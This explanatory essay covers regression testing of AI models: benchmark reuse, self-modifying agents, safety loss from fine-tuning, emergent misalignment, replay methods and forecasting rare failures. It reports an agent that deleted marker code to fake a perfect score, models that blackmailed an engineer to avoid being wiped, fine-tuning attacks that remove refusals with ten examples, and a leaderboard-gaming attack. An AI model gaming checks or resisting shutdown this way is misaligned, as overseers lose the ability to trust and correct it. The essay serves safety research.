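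| New version compared with | Proposals slowly get worse (starts at 78.7%) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (starts at 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| First version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version let the software lose almost 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the software lose much of what it had gained. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

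This stricter policy slows good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the versions in use cleared an average of 75 percent of healthy patients over the run, compared with 77 percent when the software only had to match the last version.

A fixed baseline also takes work to maintain. The bank has to keep the old model, or at least its answers, and regrade those answers whenever it changes the grader. If the bank decides that the old assistant refused too many honest customers, someone has to approve a new baseline, and each new baseline allows another small drop.

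### Choosing updates by their score

Developers can fit a model to a test suite without training on it. Suppose the bank fine-tunes 20 candidates, each of which fails 2 percent of the time, and tests them on the same 1,000 prompts. They will average about 20 failures, but by luck the best will typically have about 12. If the bank picks that one and reports a failure rate of 1.2 percent, the model will still fail on about 2 percent of new prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes using one part of the examples to choose the candidate and another to evaluate it, then repeating this over several splits.

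The problem can get worse when earlier results influence later attempts. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that the usual guarantees require the model to be independent of the test data. If developers fix k models in advance and test them on n examples, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If they choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, it can grow as √(k/n).

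Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers.

1. Submit 1,000 sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50 percent.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is right slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final answers should score about 61 percent on this test but only 50 percent on any other questions. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team does something similar when it keeps every training change that raises the score.

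### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less about the scores. Their method, the *Ladder*, works like this with a step size of 1 percentage point:

1. Keep a record of the best published failure rate, say 5 percent.
2. Measure the new model's failure rate on the hidden test.
3. If it is more than 1 point below the record, round it to the nearest point and publish it as the new record. For example, 3.7 percent becomes 4 percent.
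4. Otherwise, publish the old record again. A model that fails 4.4 percent of the time gets the answer "5 percent".

Developers therefore can't exploit small differences due to luck. The record can improve at most about 100 times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of feedback than if every model received an exact score. This limits the number of models that developers could reach by following the feedback, and the test only has to be accurate for those.

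The Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error tenfold, but it raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only about a quarter. When Blum and Hardt applied the method to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest that had already shown little overfitting, the ranking hardly changed.

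In regression testing, the bank needs to know whether a new version is slightly worse or much worse, but the Ladder repeats the old record in both cases. Dwork and colleagues offer a more suitable method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden data. The bank could have a separate team run the suite and tell the developers only whether each version passed. But then the developers couldn't read the failed answers, which they need to fix the problem.

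*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) calculates how accurate such a test stays when developers learn only whether each model beat the record. With 5,000 examples and at most 50 submissions, the measured error rate is within 2.4 percentage points of the true rate for the first record-holder and within 4.7 for the seventh. These limits hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence.

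If several teams share a test suite and each gets feedback on its own record, the suite may have to grow in proportion to the number of teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derived this result for contestants with several accounts.

Reporting many categories weakens the protection further. A model can set a record for refusing financial crime without setting one in any other category, so developers get new information more often. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the required test size can again grow with √k once the number of categories reaches a multiple of log k. A safety suite such as SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories, could easily reach that threshold.

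They also attacked four language-model benchmarks that each report five to ten scores. When the leaderboard revealed the scores of every model that no earlier model had matched or beaten on all tasks, the attack inflated scores by up to 8.4 points in 90 percent of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, this figure was 4.1 points. The attacks used thousands of submissions, so these results don't show how much ordinary development inflates scores.

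### What years of reuse did to benchmarks

Image recognition researchers reused the same test sets for almost a decade, apparently with less harm than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new versions dropped by 3 to 15 percent for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 percent for ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026).

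Reuse doesn't seem to have caused the drop. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to fit the old test. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with more than one point gained on the new one. The new images were probably slightly harder. A bank relying on a similar suite could still tell which of its versions was better, but it could be badly wrong about how often they fail.

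Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements, which has the same effect as using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) instead points to the similarity between models. If a hundred models make mostly the same mistakes, testing them all provides much less information to exploit than testing a hundred unrelated ones.

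Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are simple. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, then compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. New agents largely reproduced the results from these prompts without access to the test feedback, so the strategies can't have depended on many details of the test. But when the original agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise their score at all costs, they overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on held-out data.

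The evidence from safety test suites is more worrying but harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one safety filter scored 91.0 percent on public prompts and 33.8 percent on new ones. The new prompts also disguised their harmful purpose better, so the drop may not be due only to their being new. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that models' safety varies widely between categories of risk, and compares this to overfitting on the kinds of risk that appeared in training.

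*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) presents an updated safety suite whose new prompts were harder on average. The largest score drops were among the models that complied more with harmful requests. If the safest models had mainly learned the old prompts, we would expect their scores to drop the most. But when new prompts are also harder, we can't determine how much of a drop comes from reusing the old prompts.

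### Held-out and refreshed tests

Testers can keep some of the bank's prompts hidden and use them only before a major release, or regularly replace old prompts with new ones. New prompts also help when the old ones have become too easy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together for small differences to mean much.

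Hidden prompts soon run out. The bank can divide 1,000 prompts into ten sets of 100 and run ten fresh tests, but a clean result on 100 prompts only shows that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for a clean result on all 1,000.

Replacing prompts makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the old version failed 1 percent of the old suite and the new version fails 3 percent of the refreshed one. The model may have become less safe, or the prompts may be harder. To find out, the bank has to run the old version on the refreshed suite, which is another reason to keep old versions. If the old version fails 4 percent, the new version is probably safer.

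### AI systems that modify themselves

Some AI systems rewrite their own code, so each version can influence the next update and how it is tested. Researchers have tried several rules for deciding which changes to keep.

The strictest rule requires a proof before each update. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a theoretical system that starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code and a *utility function*, a formula for how well it is doing. The system may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful and that making it now is better than continuing to search for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted change is therefore globally optimal. Bad updates cannot accumulate if the axioms are true, but the utility function may still leave out something people care about.

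Such proofs are very hard to find for real systems. For example, a new testing tool might help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with benchmark scores. Their system modifies the code around a language model, while the model's weights stay fixed. It repeats four steps:

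1. Pick an earlier version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have that version study its own test results and propose an improvement.
3. Have it edit its own code to make the change.
4. Test the new version on programming tasks, and keep it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the Polyglot benchmark. Some of the improvement carried over to tests the system had not used. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot. The version developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

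The Darwin Gödel Machine does not guarantee that a change is an improvement. It keeps some versions that score worse, because they may lead to better ones later. High scores can also be misleading. In a separate experiment, the system's task was to stop its language model from inventing the results of tools it had not run. The scoring program detected invented results by looking for special markers in the model's text. One version removed the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to change them. It received a perfect score without solving the problem, while a version that had made real progress scored 1.67 out of 2.

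### Spending a fixed error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with a statistical test that limits the total risk over all updates. This test accepts a change only if there is strong evidence that it improves the score, whereas the bank's usual test accepts an update unless there is evidence of harm.

Suppose the total *error budget* is 5 percent. The kth test may then have a risk of at most 5/(k(k + 1)) percent of accepting a change that is not an improvement. This is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these risks never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests there are. So with at least 95 percent probability, every accepted change improves the true score.

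This guarantee requires the developers to choose each candidate before they draw the examples for its final test. Failed attempts also count against the budget, and the system must not be able to change the test or how attempts are counted.

The drawback is that later tests need stronger evidence. By the 20th test, the allowed risk is 0.012 percent. In a simulation, a test with up to 512 samples had a 28.7 percent chance of accepting one small improvement at the usual 5 percent level, but a 4.6 percent chance at the level allowed for the tenth test.

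The benefit of the error budget varied between experiments. In 2,000 runs of a numerical task, a quick check accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of runs. The error budget prevented this in every run and raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 percent test for each change did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In other simulations, the budget caused fewer errors than the ordinary test, but almost all the errors it avoided were changes that had no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes and ended with worse scores.

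Wu and colleagues then tried the method on an image classifier. It accepted one change, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The next candidate looked 0.43 points better during development, but the final test found no improvement and the method rejected it. Two changes are too few to check the guarantee in practice. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several results from earlier experiments as certified improvements.

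The guarantee covers the average of one chosen score, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters. It is also hard to use for safety testing, because the bank will often want an update that adds a feature and leaves safety unchanged. The bank can't prove that such an update improves safety. If it allows a small drop in safety instead, drift becomes possible again.

Feng, Emerson and Simon considered similar budgets for medical software. They found that strict control over an unlimited period leaves too little budget to approve good updates. Their policies therefore limit errors within a moving window of 15 rounds, so old tests eventually stop counting against the budget. They suggest that experts could also review the software thoroughly every couple of years. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such methods control errors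 only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. For the bank, this condition would fail if fraudsters changed their tactics.

### Changing everything except the checker

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs and can modify their own prompts, tools and working methods. The agents could not change the proof checker or the code that calculates their scores. Whenever an agent reported success, a protected program checked its proof against the original theorem and rejected the proof if it contained placeholders for missing steps.

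An agent that rewrites itself may get worse at finding proofs, but it can't get credit for an incorrect proof unless Lean or the protected code has a bug. This guarantee doesn't weaken as updates accumulate. The guarantee is possible only because a correct proof has an exact definition, which a safe answer does not.

Li and colleagues also made the tests harder as the agents improved, replacing some tasks that every agent had solved. To keep scores comparable, they ran the best agent on both the old and new tests. If it solved 40 percent of the old tasks and 32 percent of the new ones, for example, they would multiply later scores by 1.25. Over the whole run, these factors multiplied to 3.17. Any errors in the factors multiply too, so a fixed set of 244 held-out problems provided a more reliable comparison.

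On those problems, the first agent solved 12.7 percent and the best later agent solved 45.1 percent. In a second run, where the tests stayed the same, the best result was 32.0 percent. Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind. They also tried nine agents from the first run on the held-out problems but only two from the second. The best of nine scores is more likely to be high by luck than the best of two, so the real advantage of changing the tests may be smaller.

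## How fine-tuning for one purpose changes safety elsewhere

A bigger test suite and a fixed baseline help only if the tests cover the behaviour that an update has changed. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant to explain mortgages and then tests it only on mortgage questions, the assistant may pass every test even though it has become more willing to help someone write a threatening letter.

### Ten examples

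Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, using thousands or even millions of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this training survives when customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced. Their test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harm. They tried three kinds of training data:

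- **Harmful examples.** Ten harmful requests with harmful answers made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. The training cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service.
- **Examples of obedience.** Another ten examples contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obeying the user first. Both models then complied with almost any harmful request, so a filter that looks for toxic training data would not have prevented the damage.
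- **Ordinary examples.** Popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, such as Alpaca, also weakened refusals, though less.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* shows that the choice of harmless training examples greatly affects safety. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers on the test. After training on 100 of the harmful examples from Qi and colleagues, it gave harmful answers 75 percent of the time. The researchers also sorted the Alpaca questions into 20 groups by how the model represents them internally. When they trained the model instead on 100 harmless questions from a single group, most of which asked for lists, it gave harmful answers 56 percent of the time. The rate was 69 percent after training on 100 similar questions from another harmless collection.

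The researchers suspect that the model overfits when the examples are all alike, and so loses some of what it learned before. This is a risk for the bank because companies usually fine-tune on similar examples. A hundred mortgage questions in the same format could do more damage than a hundred varied examples.

### Training until the model is good at its task

These experiments don't show that every fine-tuning run makes a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that many studies choose their training settings arbitrarily, while a real developer would choose the version that performs the new task best. So they trained each of four models with several settings, for five passes through the data, and picked the most accurate version of each. The table shows what share of the answers to their 1,840 safety prompts Llama Guard marked as harmful.

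| Model | Before fine-tuning | After school mathematics | After science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

The smaller Qwen model became much safer. Most of the other changes were small enough that another random seed might have reversed them. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes and then recovered. Nobody has explained the recovery, but it is another reason for the bank to test the exact version it will release.

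Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method for preserving a model's safety during fine-tuning. It compares the model's weights before and after safety training and uses the difference to define the directions that matter for safety. If part of a later update points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them.

This made both Llama models safer but less accurate. In the safest version of the smaller one, the share of harmful answers after science training fell from 10.8 to 6.0 percent, and accuracy fell from 55 to 46 percent. The same method failed on the larger Qwen model, where even the safest version gave harmful answers slightly more often than the model with ordinary fine-tuning (6.6 percent compared with 5.7) and was 10 points less accurate. Developers who use such a method still need to test whether it worked.

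### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded about 20 percent of the answers as misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

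They trained three other versions of the model to find out what caused this:

- One learned to write secure code in response to similar requests. It gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem.
- Another learned the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as teaching a class on security. It gave almost no misaligned answers either. The effect therefore depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code.
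- The third learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more often than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.

The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so a suite made up entirely of unsafe requests, such as SORRY-Bench, could have missed most of the change. A test of whether the model's programs run could also have missed it.

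The effect varied between models. A Qwen coding model trained on the same examples gave misaligned answers only about 5 percent of the time. The models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a format that looked like code.

Other training data besides insecure code can produce the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to open questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. This matters for the bank because it might fine-tune its assistant on old conversations in which employees recommended risky investments.

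*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) examined the internal activity of affected models. The researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly influenced whether a model gave misaligned answers, and they linked it to toxic characters in the original training text. This suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen a kind of character the model already knows how to imitate, rather than teach it a separate bad habit for each subject. The model then answers questions on every subject as that character. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect.

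Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why a narrowly fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers to some questions and not others. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question. They could predict from this activity how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, even though the two covered different subjects.

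Predictions like these might help the bank choose which prompts to test before it trains anything, but they would not cover kinds of questions that nobody had thought to include. Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the training schedule for one narrow task, but they found no model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

### Why a model forgets

Fine-tuning on insecure code teaches a model something bad, but even harmless data can weaken refusals, because a model can lose old skills while it learns new ones. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

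A model with only two weights, v and w, shows how fine-tuning for one task can make a model less safe elsewhere. Suppose the model refuses harmful requests correctly when v + w = 2, and it starts with v = 1 and w = 1. A bank then fine-tunes it on a new task that requires v = 3. Training moves v to 3 and leaves w at 1, since w has no effect on the task. The sum is now 4, so the model no longer refuses correctly. This happens even though the new data contains nothing harmful, because the training did not constrain the sum to stay at 2.

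The model could have done both tasks with v = 3 and w = −1. If the bank mixes refusal examples into the new training data, training will move the weights to those values, because they are the only ones that give zero error on both tasks.

The order of training also matters, because whatever the bank trains on last works best. Suppose the bank first trains only on the new task, which gives v = 3 and w = 1, and then trains on refusals again. Both weights affect refusals equally, so both fall by 1, to v = 2 and w = 0. The model refuses correctly again but has lost half of what it learned about the new task. The bank could repair the damage by alternating between the new task and refusals many times, but mixing the examples is simpler.

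A real model has billions of weights, so many more combinations of weights usually satisfy both requirements. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two common ways to look for such a combination. Developers can add safety examples to the new training data or keep the weights close to those of the safe model.

### Methods that preserve refusals

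In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several methods from *continual learning*, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, on judging whether film reviews were positive, or on writing code. The table shows how often Llama Guard rated the model's answers unsafe afterwards, averaged over three collections of harmful requests.

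| Method | How it limits forgetting | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | It doesn't | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax | Merges the weights from before and after the task | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| LwF | Keeps the model's internal values on the new data close to their old ones | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
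| A-GEM | Corrects training steps that would increase errors on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| DER | Replays stored safety examples along with the old model's scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples and briefly unlearns less important details | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The purpose of an update is a poor guide to how much it will affect safety. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics damaged safety about ten times as much as fine-tuning on film reviews, though neither subject has anything to do with harmful requests.

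The toy model suggests why EWC did badly. Because v and w both matter for refusals, EWC discourages any change to either, although changing them together in opposite directions would do no harm. If it weighs each change as heavily as an error on the new task, training stops at v = 2 and w = 1, which is wrong for both tasks. In the experiment, EWC also reduced the share of programming problems the model solved from 20.7 to 8.5 percent.

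Refresh Learning produced the fewest unsafe answers, but its accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4 to 87.3 percent. Alssum and colleagues recommend *Dark Experience Replay* (DER) as the best compromise. It scored 2.8 percentage points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, 1.0 lower on film reviews and 1.8 lower on code.

### How DER works

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. DER uses these scores to record how the safe model behaved.

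1. Before the update, choose some safety prompts and save the safe model's logits for them. Alssum and colleagues used 250 prompts for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code, which was 5 percent of the task data.
2. During fine-tuning, measure the model's error on the new task as usual.
3. Run the current model on stored prompts as well. Subtract the saved logits from the current ones, square the differences and add them up.
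4. Multiply this sum by a constant λ, add it to the error on the new task, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Suppose a stored prompt is a request for a fake invoice. The safe model gave "Sorry" a logit of 4 and "Sure" a logit of 1. If these were the only two choices, it would output "Sorry" about 95 percent of the time. Partway through the mortgage training, the logits have drifted to 2.5 and 2, and the probability of "Sorry" has fallen to 62 percent. The penalty is λ × (1.5² + 1²), or 3.25λ. Training therefore pushes both logits back towards their old values while the model continues to learn about mortgages.

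Replaying only the refusal text would train the model to answer "Sorry". The saved logits also record how much more likely the safe model was to answer "Sorry" than each alternative, so each stored example contains more information.

The value of λ sets how much weight the bank gives to old behaviour. If it is too small, the model forgets that behaviour, and if it is too large, the model can't learn the new task.

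### Harmful data and too many refusals

Alssum and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful requests and harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, 77 to 87 percent of answers to harmful requests were unsafe. With DER, the figure was between 1.7 and 5.9 percent. With A-GEM, which had done well on clean data, it rose to between 6.8 and 16.6 percent, probably because the harmful examples and the stored refusals pushed the weights in opposite directions.

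When a tenth of the data was harmful, LwF did about as well as DER, and on mathematics it kept unsafe answers to 2.7 percent. When a fifth was harmful, its unsafe answers rose to 55.6 percent, while DER's stayed at 3.5 percent. A protective method can therefore pass a test under one set of conditions and fail badly under slightly worse ones.

DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. After training on the mathematics data with a tenth of it harmful, the model refused 14.4 percent of these requests with DER, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With LwF it refused only 3.0 percent, so DER is not the best choice for every purpose. The bank's assistant might start to refuse customers who ask how to recognise a fake invoice, and a test suite made up only of harmful requests would miss these refusals.

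Storing only 50 safety prompts instead of 250 made little difference, raising DER's share of unsafe answers on the same data from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. DER also reduced unsafe answers in two other model families, though Alssum and colleagues tested these only on mathematics. The share fell from 83.7 to 7.1 percent for Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 percent for Gemma-2B.

These experiments had only two stages, safety training followed by one task, so they don't show whether 250 stored prompts would still protect the assistant after twenty tasks. The bank would also have to decide which model's logits to save. Saving the original safe model's logits would help prevent small losses from building up, as a fixed baseline does.

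### Good behaviour that spreads

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, the right training might spread good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three tests that used fictional situations to tempt it into blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

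Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. That had been enough for a chatbot, but good behaviour in conversation did not fully carry over to situations where the model could act. For the same reason, the bank can't rely on a suite of conversations to test an assistant that can transfer money.

They first tried the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which the assistant always resisted temptation. The results depended on what the examples contained:

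| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with the assistant reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was very different from the tests. In the advice data, a user describes a dilemma, and the assistant explains what it thinks the user should do. The assistant is not in danger and has no tools. Yet this data worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that resembled the tests.

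The two methods differed more on an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misalignment on this audit, while the model trained on advice performed best overall. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on situations like the tests. The model almost never committed blackmail in those situations, but in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was broader.

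The advice data was effective partly because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, even though the data still differed from the tests. In the insecure-code experiment, training on the same code was harmless if the user had a good reason to ask for it. In both cases, a model seems to learn from the apparent reasons for an action as well as from the action.

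Kutasov and colleagues also found that broad training helped. They reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would survive training on an unrelated subject such as mortgages. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their current tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

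### How far such training carries

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the success of the advice data had not solved the general problem. Lindsey's team now wants to use what it can see inside models to predict how training will affect their alignment.

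Training a model to do better on benchmarks can sometimes improve its behavior beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks without making the model less capable. Their best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark they had not used and in audits with longer conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

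This result conflicts with Kutasov and colleagues less than it seems to. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once, so they could not succeed by fitting the details of one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations, for example. The agents also worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Reducing deception across several tests is good evidence about deception, but much weaker evidence about a problem that nobody was measuring.

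### Choosing tests after an update

After the mortgage update, the bank has to test both how the system handles mortgages and behaviour that seems unrelated to them.

Suppose an update makes the assistant fail 10 percent of the time in one of 20 areas, and each area is equally likely to be the one affected. If all 1,000 prompts in the bank test the area closest to the update, there is only a 5 percent chance that they test the affected area. If 50 prompts test each area, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 99.5 percent, since 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995. With a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance would be about 40 percent, still much higher than 5 percent.

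In practice, some areas are more likely to change than others. The experiments that taught a model to associate joy with vermilion, for example, found weaker effects on unrelated themes. It makes sense to use more prompts near the purpose of the update, as long as some remain for everything else. For the mortgage update, the bank should include:

- harmful requests on subjects other than mortgages and fraud
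- open questions that don't ask for anything harmful, since the insecure-code model failed on these
- harmless requests that look harmful, to catch unnecessary refusals
- tasks in which the assistant can use its tools
- prompts in the same format as the training data, as well as ordinary conversation.

The bank should also record which tests influenced the training. If developers wrote training examples to resemble a test, a pass shows that the assistant learned those examples. The bank should still run that test, in case a later update undoes the training. To find out whether the assistant behaves well more generally, the bank needs different kinds of tests, written by people who don't help choose the training data.

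## Behaviour that a fixed suite does not reach

Even a suite that covers many areas can miss very rare failures, because the bank can't write enough prompts to catch them all. The suite can also give a false picture of a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, or whose behaviour depends on what it expects a grader to reward. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix either of these problems.

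### Forecasting rare failures

When the assistant passes 1,000 random tests, the 3/n rule still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how to learn more from the same prompts. They measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model answers it harmfully, rather than recording only whether each answer was harmful. A model that almost always refuses a prompt may still comply once in 10,000 attempts.

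These probabilities vary enormously, and much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n, it roughly follows the formula

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are positive constants that they estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test set. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

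Suppose the bank measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 fraud prompts. One in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 8 to 4, so we expect it to halve again with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of prompts (n) | −log Q(n) | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
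| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 32% |

If the bank ran each of its 1,000 prompts once, the assistant would almost certainly pass them all. But if fraudsters sent a million prompts of the same kind, the forecast would be about six harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to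 all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. To cover every harmful answer, the bank would have to run each prompt a hundred times or more. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale and correctly forecast, in 75 percent of cases, whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

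The forecast can fail for several reasons:

- Real prompts may differ from the test prompts. Fraudsters change their wording when an attempt fails, and the formula assumes that they don't.
- The ten worst prompts may be unusual by luck, or the sample may be too small for the pattern to have set in.
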